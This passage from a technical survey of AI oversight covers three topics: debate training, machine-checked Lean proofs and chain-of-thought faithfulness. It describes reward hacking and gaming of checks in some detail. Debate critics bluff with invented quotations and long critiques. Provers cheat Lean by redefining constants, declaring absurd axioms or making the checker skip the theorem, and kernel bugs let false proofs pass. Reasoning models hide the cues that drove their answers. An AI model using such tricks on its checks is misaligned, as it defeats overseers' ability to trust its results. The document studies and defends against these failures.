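Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Process supervision usually requires a model to show its steps and also checks or rewards each one. In this experiment, the proposer had to show its steps, but nobody rewarded it for each valid step or searched the steps for faults. The same weak judge still gave one verdict on the whole response, and presenting the steps as a numbered list did not make that verdict harder to win.

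Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions did not help either. The policy gamed this comparison faster than it gamed verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preference depended partly on things other than correctness.

Another experiment, which used a fifth of the training problems, suggests why gaming spreads so easily. The policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones when the reward came from known answers, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. A trick that persuades the judge probably works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. This fits the earlier result that a tiny model exploited a checker's mistake when many multiplication problems shared it, but not when every problem had a different one.

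### What the critics learned

Training rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected, including correct ones. The critic was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm solutions that had no important flaw. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved much like a critic instructed to attack.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but this usually failed to persuade the normal judge. In one debate, the critic attacked a correct solution by inventing a contradiction in its treatment of a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations, claimed that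 the proposer had misread the question and wrote in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge.

Length swayed the judge even more. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew substantially and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

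The word limits solved this problem, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and the critic then has to leave something out. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, though accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues conclude that players trained with debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The critic could learn to tell whether a solution was correct, so its weakness had another cause. In a separate test, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the known answers to train only the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.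 Either problem would limit how much debate helps, even when the critic can identify the correct verdict.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and found similar behaviour, but was less reassured. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was a weaker model. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weaker judge it outperformed a proposer trained without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The main comparison used only one run of each kind.

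Accuracy can rise while verdicts get worse because training compares solutions with each other. As an invented example, suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge then accepts only 20% of right solutions, but that is still four times the 5% rate for wrong ones. The gap *J* from the earlier discussion of random errors is 1 − 0.05 − 0.80 = 0.15, which is small but positive, so training continues to favour right answers.

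The two teams also used different baselines. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model in the other experiment could already solve most of the easier problems, and that its solutions were easy to judge. A critic had little gaming to prevent, so the effect of its own tricks was easier to see. That team compared the judge's later verdicts with good early ones. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge was bad at catching gaming on its own, so even a critic that quibbled was an improvement over the bad verdicts the team used for comparison, which the judge reached without a critic.

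They also differ over how honest a critic needs to be. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only the proposer's first answer when people use the trained model, and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the solutions get better. They are less comfortable with the tricks they saw, since the critic was supposed to win by looking for flaws rather than by shouting.

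The argument is sound for training, where a false objection mostly just lowers the proposer's reward. It is weaker for other uses of debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers who want to catch misbehaviour in a finished model could sometimes run the whole debate again while the model is in use. A critic that has learned to attack every answer would then raise so many false alarms that an overseer would learn little from its objections.

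Carro and colleagues see both experiments as signs that debate is a promising way to train models, but they consider preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. The evidence supports that assessment, since a critic made it harder for the proposer to get false answers accepted but easier for another party to get true answers rejected.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

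Reinforcement learning with two players is expensive and hard to stabilise, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment compared forms of debate by using best-of-N sampling to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the debate and estimated how likely each solution was to be right.

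From such a pool, it is possible to calculate what stronger or weaker selection would do without generating anything new. If the researchers rank *N* solutions from worst to best by the judge's score and keep the best of *n* random draws, the solution with rank *k* is chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten, and 33% with twenty. The researchers selected critiques in the same way, except that they favoured those that lowered the proposer's score.

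The main experiment covered 28 questions drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and Lean proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. The debaters' output cost about $500 per question and the judge's about $3. At those prices, the whole set would cost roughly $14,000. That is a lot for 28 questions, but this approach avoids a full training run for every version of debate.

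On the ten programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. With a critic added, stronger selection raised accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and debate improved it further. Giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as a debate would use did not produce the same gains on either task.

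The results differed in Lean, where the judge had to predict whether a proof would pass Lean's checker. A critic reduced gaming there too, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the proposer more likely to win, apparently because a confident defence of a faulty proof misled the judge. Extra thinking by the proposer worked better than debate.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably change accuracy compared with using an ordinary one. The same was true of rebuttals. This seems to undermine a central idea of debate, that the pressure to defeat an opponent makes the critic useful. But the test could easily have missed a small benefit, because stronger selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, which makes the estimates noisier just when an effect should appear.

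A follow-up by one of the researchers suggests that the comparison also mixed two effects of extra critiques. They can give a steadier estimate of a solution's quality when the judge's scores are averaged over all of them, and they can supply one especially harsh critique. Averaging helped a great deal, but picking the harshest critique added little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. Several ordinary critics may therefore be more useful than one trained to win.

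Results varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, better critics helped by finding an input on which the program failed. In one of these problems, a token moves at random between neighbouring points on a tree until it has visited them all, and the program used a guessed formula for the average number of moves. A weak critique used a row of three points as a test case, with the token starting in the middle. It gave an average of 6, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique gave an average of 4 for the same case, which contradicted the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

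The formula is wrong, but so is the stronger critique. The token needs one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other end, so the right value is 5. The critic found a real counterexample but miscalculated its value, and the judge could not have checked the calculation because it had to answer with a single word. A judge can reach the right verdict even when the criticism is wrong, so a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the criticism was correct.

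Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and they consider it essential to train the critic together with the proposer. The two results may be compatible. During training, a frozen critic stays the same while the proposer has thousands of problems on which to learn what the critic misses. Best-of-N sampling never changes the model, so the model can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Neither group has tested this thoroughly, because Kenton and colleagues' runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment did no training.

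### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

All of these experiments used simple debates with one to three turns about a whole solution, not the recursive protocols that have equilibrium guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on a recursive protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which one model (the prover) splits claims and another (the estimator) assigns probabilities.

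The experiments used questions about long stories and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in each role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. In a transcript from a 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little connection to the original claim, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time. An 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 steps and did no better.

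Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because training may not find the behaviour that good incentives favour in theory. Their experiment can't establish this, though it may be true. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and one that barely changes in training hasn't responded to any incentives. They acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts probably contributed. The result shows that testing the central promise of the recursive protocols requires more capable models than these.

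### The cost of training, and the limits of known answers

Debate made training slower and more complicated. The DeepMind team needed more steps to reach peak accuracy, partly because the learning rate was lower and partly because critiques took up half of each batch. Adding a rebuttal reduces solutions to a third of the batch. Every solution also requires a critique with its own private reasoning, and the judge has more to read each time it votes. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but learning to criticise may interfere with learning to solve. Separate models would avoid this but double the memory.

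None of this requires more human labels. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results, while models from one generation judge the next. They argue that it is impractical for people to judge long tasks directly, since a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. But auditing still takes real work, as the word limits in this experiment came from trial and error, and a different judge or task may need different ones.

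Known answers made that trial and error much easier. The researchers could see accuracy collapse when critiques had no limit and confirm that limits fixed the problem. Without an answer key, they would still have noticed the critic winning almost every debate, but they would have found it much harder to tell whether a critic that won half its debates did so by finding flaws or by bluffing.

Mathematics may also make false arguments unusually easy to refute. A critic can often settle a dispute about a formula with one counterexample, but no such test exists for the quality of a research proposal or the maintainability of a program. A judge of such work therefore has less evidence for rejecting a persuasive but wrong argument. In another respect, the mathematics problems were harder to judge than they needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right rather than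 whether the reasoning was valid. Flawed reasoning could still reach the correct answer by luck, so a judge that found a flaw might have to solve the problem itself to be sure.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by replacing the answer key with a much stronger model and training smaller models with a weaker judge. Gao and colleagues similarly used a large reward model as the ground truth. The test would show whether debate stops a policy from exploiting the weaker judge, but it would not detect mistakes that both judges make.

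## What does a machine-checked proof rule out, and what does it leave open?

The judges in those debates were language models reading prose, so a confident defence of a faulty proof could mislead them. A proof checker is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to every step, so tone and length don't affect it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that a computer has usually checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the system most popular with mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

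### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states that n + 0 = n for every natural number *n*. The second line is the proof. Lean accepts the command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", because both sides come out the same when it evaluates them.

Lean's front end translates the first line into an exact proposition and expands `rfl` into a *proof term*, which spells out the whole argument. In Lean, every proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A small program called the *kernel* checks that the proof term's type matches the statement. If the statement were n + 1 = n, no proof term would have the right type, and the kernel would reject whatever the front end produced.

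Lean's front end is large and complicated, but its mistakes should do no harm as long as the kernel checks its output. If the kernel has no bugs and Lean's logic is consistent, the kernel is sound in the strict sense, no matter how long a policy trains against it.

Proofs also rest on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but a user can declare others. The keyword `sorry` lets a writer skip a step using a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. Lean can print the list of axioms behind any theorem. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is unfinished even if the file compiles.

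### A valid proof of the wrong claim

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false.

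That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is harder to notice. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose in Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simplified version of the trick looks like this:

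```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h6 : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The second line seems to say that some pair of primes adds up to *n*, because it says their sum minus *n* is zero. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The last line can therefore prove the theorem for every *n* by choosing 3 and 3. Karazoupis submitted the misleading statement to a public checking service, and all six of its kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the submitted statement is true. Karazoupis also tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equals only one of them, 6.

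During training, a policy may have to write the formal statement as well as the proof. If the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts the proof, training will favour mistranslations that make the proof easy.

### Gaming the software around the kernel

The best-documented cases of gaming so far exploited the programs that prepare a proof for the kernel or report its result, rather than the kernel itself.

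DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. The command `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might help. Under certain conditions it left a step unproved without the usual `sorry` warning, so an unfinished proof could compile and pass a scan for that word. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled in their own experiments. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition, they found these fake successes:

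| Attempts per problem | Plain sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher counts to the search method. Even small counts matter here because the model solves very few of the benchmark's 659 problems. Another team's comparison lists the model's score with 32 attempts as 1.4%, or about nine problems, so a handful of fake proofs could double the apparent result.

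That comparison comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the researchers' own model gamed its reward. The model, built by the Chinese company Meituan, has 560 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, a program checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem still had its original wording. The model could edit the rest of the file, because legitimate proofs often need helper lemmas before the main theorem. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate rose sharply. The researchers examined the proofs and found nine kinds of cheating, which attack three different things.

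| What the trick attacks | The patterns |
|---|---|
| The meaning of the statement | Replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name; adding a global variable that carries a contradictory premise; redefining a background concept; supplying a false local rule, such as one that makes every number divide every other; changing a definition the problem relies on |
| The permitted assumptions | Declaring an absurd axiom and deriving the theorem from it |
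| The software that processes the file | Telling Lean to stop reading before it reaches the theorem; changing Lean's syntax or suppressing its errors; marking definitions as "unsafe" to permit circular reasoning |

One illustration uses a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. A non-empty set of positive integers contains, for each member *n*, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that the set contains every positive integer. If the problem file defines a quantity called "year" as 2025, a cheating proof can redefine it as 15. The difference is then zero, which every positive integer divides, so the theorem becomes trivial although its wording hasn't changed.

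Wang and colleagues wrote a parser that compares the structure of the submitted file with that of the original problem, added this check to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Trained with the loopholes (step 100) | Trained with the repair (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
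| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Parser also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the first model's 999 proofs that passed the old checks, 713 (71%) failed the new parser. The repair raised the share of valid proofs from 27.9% to 48.7%, so gaming had replaced many valid proofs. Even after the repair, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks (29%) failed the parser, perhaps because training resumed from a model that had already begun to game the checks.

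### Closing the loopholes

The simplest defence is to freeze the theorem statement and everything before it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which lets its agents change only the body of a proof. Nearly all of the catalogued tricks require changing something earlier in the file. An axiom allowlist catches other shortcuts by rejecting any proof that depends on an assumption outside an agreed list. This would have caught the fake DeepSeek proofs, which compiled but depended on `sorryAx`. EasyProver enforces the list with Comparator, a Lean tool that checks the finished file separately from the software the agents used while searching for a proof.

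These measures leave the kernel itself as a target, and in July 2026 people found serious bugs in it with the help of AI. One of these bugs worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), but the next one did.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The file contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" exploited a missing type check in the kernel. De Moura is Lean's chief architect, and his team had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026)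 confirms that the bug could have let a false proof past Comparator too.

The false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the week-old version Kumar used had a different one, and the proof exploited both. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes were found by deliberately searching for bugs, so they don't quite contradict Paulson's point about proofs in ordinary use, but they do show that the second kernel offers some protection.

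How much protection several kernels offer depends on whether they share mistakes, as with panels of judges. The checker lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stronger response. Lean has included four additional kernels since October, and one of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it is consistent, assuming that a standard form of set theory is. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so the team also made a version in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

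A user also has to read the verdict from the right place. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found that a bug in Lean's text handling made it display a check mark beside a nonsensical proof. The kernel's rules were not at fault, but an overseer who relied on the check mark would still have accepted the proof.

This danger still seems to be mainly a future one. Joachim Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. DeepSeek's prover is a partial exception, since it learned to exploit a flaw in Lean's surrounding software. If the theorem statement is frozen, only allowlisted axioms are accepted, and several up-to-date kernels check the proof, a policy would have to find a single proof that exploits bugs in every kernel. That is far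 more work than redefining a number, though AI has become much better at finding such bugs.

### What the proofs of 2026 established

Until recently, this kind of checking was rare because formalising mathematics took so much work. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, *autoformalisation*, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, became practical at a much larger scale. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines.

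On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal model, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code but, according to Xena, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

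The withdrawals alone are weak evidence about Lean. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of being in one of those. The better argument is that Lean's kernel won't accept a step that depends on a wrong sign, so a formal proof of the withdrawn results would have had to fix the error or take another route.

Lean code attached to a manuscript doesn't always prove the manuscript's main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the cover could easily think that Lean had checked the main result.

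Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the written one. An earlier set of ten results from OpenAI met the mechanical standards, with no `sorry` and no added axioms in the main files. But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a human reader still has to compare each formal statement with the conjecture named in the result's title.

This comparison can be quick if Mathlib already defines all the concepts, but some statements depend on many new definitions. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents a 43.1-million-line proof of a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. That is roughly 1/7,700 of the length of the proof, so an overseer has far less to read. But Xena's author had not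 met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that the theorem lists.

The same post argues that the successful proof is the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. A wrong definition of one of the 26 groups would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. This argument is good for an exact and demanding theorem like the classification, but it is much less reassuring when a mistake would leave a weaker statement that is still true. A reward for finished proofs would encourage that kind of mistake.

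Formalisation can also expose errors in human work. Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for one part of the classification and avoided it by using a different approach.

Checking a proof at this scale takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the author could confirm that the code compiled only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of exporting a proof to independent kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries that some people now propose. As proofs grow, overseers who lack computing power may be tempted to skip the checks that make gaming harder.

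### Checking a result or checking its argument

A sound formal proof of a correct statement may still leave the original written argument unchecked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In the first, the AI has a correct formal statement and must produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it must translate a whole text faithfully, including the steps of its arguments. An AI doing the first task can replace a faulty step in the original argument with a good one without saying so, and Lean's kernel will accept the result.

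The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Someone who wants to rely on the written argument, perhaps to reuse its method, therefore can't treat the Lean proof as a check of it, though the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the formally proved theorem.

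Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts. Overseers also need to know how often translators fail on ordinary texts, which the proof doesn't establish.

Wang and colleagues asked models to translate problem statements into Lean. They counted a success if at least one of eight attempts both compiled and was judged faithful by a panel of two language models. The second column shows the result when their model could also consult the compiler and the panel while it worked.

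| Problem set | Eight attempts | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 89.9% | 98.1% |
| ProofNet | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| CombiBench | 83.0% | 97.0% |

These rates are high, but they measure agreement with the panel. The researchers had used the same kind of check to select training data, and with feedback the model could revise its translation until the panel approved. Both steps select for translations that a fallible judge approves, and earlier sections found the most gaming under this kind of selection. If the panel wrongly approved 10% of faulty translations (an invented figure), at least one of eight independent faulty attempts would get through 57% of the time. The kernel would not catch the error, because it checks the proof and not the translation.

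### From theorems to programs

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as mathematics, because a program is a precise object and a theorem can state what it does on every possible input. A formal proof of that theorem is the certificate of correctness that the checker lacked in the coding experiments on bluffing.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives a striking example from early 2026. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, passed its tests and then proved the code correct. Ganguly and colleagues' system shows how fast the field has moved since. LongCat-Flash-Prover's best score on PutnamBench was 41.5%. EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training, proved 669 of the 672 problems in its version, or 99.6%. It also settled 597 of 600 conditions drawn from industrial software verification, by proving or refuting each one.

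These benchmarks had become too easy, so the team built a harder one from competitive programming problems. An AI agent wrote each solution in Rust. A tool translated it into Lean, and the team ran both versions on the same inputs to check that they agreed. Of 2,356 programs, 2,045 (86.8%) passed both steps. Another agent wrote statements about what each program should do, and EasyProver tried to settle them. In a sample of 2,000 statements, it proved 1,054 (52.7%) within 30 minutes each.

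The translated programs are harder to reason about than textbook mathematics because real machines have limits. For example, a proof may have to show that a sum never exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, even if the sum is correct on paper. Coverage is also narrower than one might infer from 86.8%, because the team accepted only problems that a single self-contained function could solve and left out common features such as hash tables. Most commercial software would not qualify. A statement can also be true without having been proved, so an overseer who demanded a proof would reject a good deal of correct code.

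A specification can be misstated, just as a theorem can. A natural requirement for a compression library is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement, and its proof would be very short. A developer who wants smaller files has to say so in the specification, and rewarding a policy for proofs gives it no incentive to point out the omission.

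Ganguly and colleagues guard against this in part by filtering out trivial statements and by having a different agent write the statements before the prover sees them, so the prover can't weaken its own task. They also suggest, but haven't tested, using the system for training by rewarding the specification agent when a statement turns out to be true or false as requested. That reward wouldn't depend on whether the statement captures what the user needs, so the specification agent could learn to write safe statements with little content.

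### Ordinary chains of reasoning

Formalising a language model's plain-language reasoning is harder still, because the overseer usually wants to know whether the written steps are valid, and a new Lean proof of the same conclusion wouldn't show that. Checking the written steps is the second of the two tasks that Bastounis and colleagues describe. LeanPRM already uses Lean to label steps in mathematics, where every step makes a claim that Lean can express. Even there, if each step had an independent 98% chance of being translated faithfully, a chain of twenty steps would be translated without error only 67% of the time.

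A proof checker can't verify many of the reasoning steps used outside mathematics. Suppose a model produces an argument that a company may cancel a contract because the supplier delivered late three times. Once someone has formalized the clause about late deliveries, Lean can verify that the right to cancel follows from it. Lean can't establish that the deliveries were late or that a court would read the clause that way. Those claims enter the proof as premises, so a model that can no longer hide a bad inference can still use a false premise.

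Formalisation still helps because it forces the policy to list its premises. An overseer can then focus on the evidence for a few explicit claims instead of searching the whole argument for a gap. Someone still has to judge that evidence, by looking up the delivery records or by hearing a critic who disputes them.

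## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Overseers can use written reasoning as an argument for the answer or as evidence of what the model was doing, such as whether it solved a task or cheated. An argument needs only true premises and valid steps, so a Lean proof is just as good if the model found it by luck. To serve as evidence, the reasoning must also be *faithful*, meaning it reflects what actually determined the answer.

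Suppose a company will buy 40 laptops from any supplier that can deliver them by 1 June for under £30,000. Two suppliers qualify, and the documents mention that the manager has a friend at the first one. A policy recommends the first supplier, writing that it meets both conditions because it can deliver on 20 May for £28,000. Every step is true and the conclusion follows, but the second supplier also meets both conditions, so the argument doesn't explain the choice. If the policy switches suppliers when someone edits the documents to place the friend at the second one, the friendship decided the recommendation.

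A checker that tests each step would find nothing wrong with this argument. In the access-control experiments, a program could compute the true reasons for a decision and reward explanations that cited them, but no such program exists for a language model's own choices.

The question matters most for the *chain of thought* (CoT), the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. The debaters' private reasoning in DeepMind's experiment is one example. Developers often have a second model, called a *monitor*, read the CoT for signs of cheating.

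### Right answers from wrong steps

When Elasky and colleagues piloted debates about mathematics, they found bad arguments for right answers. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The models, most obviously Qwen's, still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The team concluded that the models were "laundering reasoning", but didn't report how often this happened. The result shows that the written steps can't have justified the answers, but it doesn't show where the answers came from, and some may have been good guesses.

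This is a problem for debate because refuting a step no longer refutes the answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4. A critic can show that the method is invalid, since it would also turn 12/24 into 1/4. But 1/4 is the right answer for 16/64, so a judge ruling on the answer should accept it.

A refuted step is weaker evidence against an answer when right answers often contain bad steps. Suppose 60% of answers are right and every wrong answer contains a bad step. If 5% of right answers also contain one, finding a bad step lowers the chance that the answer is right from 60% to 7%. If 40% of right answers do, the chance falls only to 38%. Programming disputes avoid this problem, because an input that makes a program fail shows that the program itself is wrong.

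*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. Two errors may cancel, or a theorem may give the right number in a case where it doesn't apply. In a "miracle step", a correct equation appears without explanation after a series of wrong ideas. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) graded full olympiad solutions and concluded that scoring only final answers grossly overestimates models' reasoning.

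Elasky and colleagues propose grading mathematics with a rubric, so that each item is a small claim a critic can attack. A solution would then lose marks for a refuted step. This would make the written reasoning work as an argument for the answer, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model found it.

### Measuring faithfulness

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a chain of thought can mislead its reader, each needing a different test.

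| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Writing helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden content | The exact wording carries information that readers can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance falls |

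The laptop example is a cue test. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints as cues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) evaluated 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. These rates depend on the cues and on what counts as mentioning one, so the higher figures in *Lie to Me* don't show that models had become more faithful.

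*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a study that corrupted individual steps and measured the effect on the answer. Steps after about the first 70–85% of the chain had no influence. The last part of a chain of thought may therefore present the answer rather than help produce it. The paper cites another experiment in which ordinary RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy, which is possible because the reward depends only on the answer.

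OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more practical test, in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and answers a question about what the model did. The questions cover whether a hint or other change influenced the answer, which steps the model took, and properties of the output, such as whether the code cheats. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it clears. If it is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

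Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, and the gap was smaller for longer ones.

In two settings the gap remained even at greater length. In one, which involved health questions and a patient's opinion, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", as in the laptop example. Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than Sol's did, even though its chain of thought had become less revealing.

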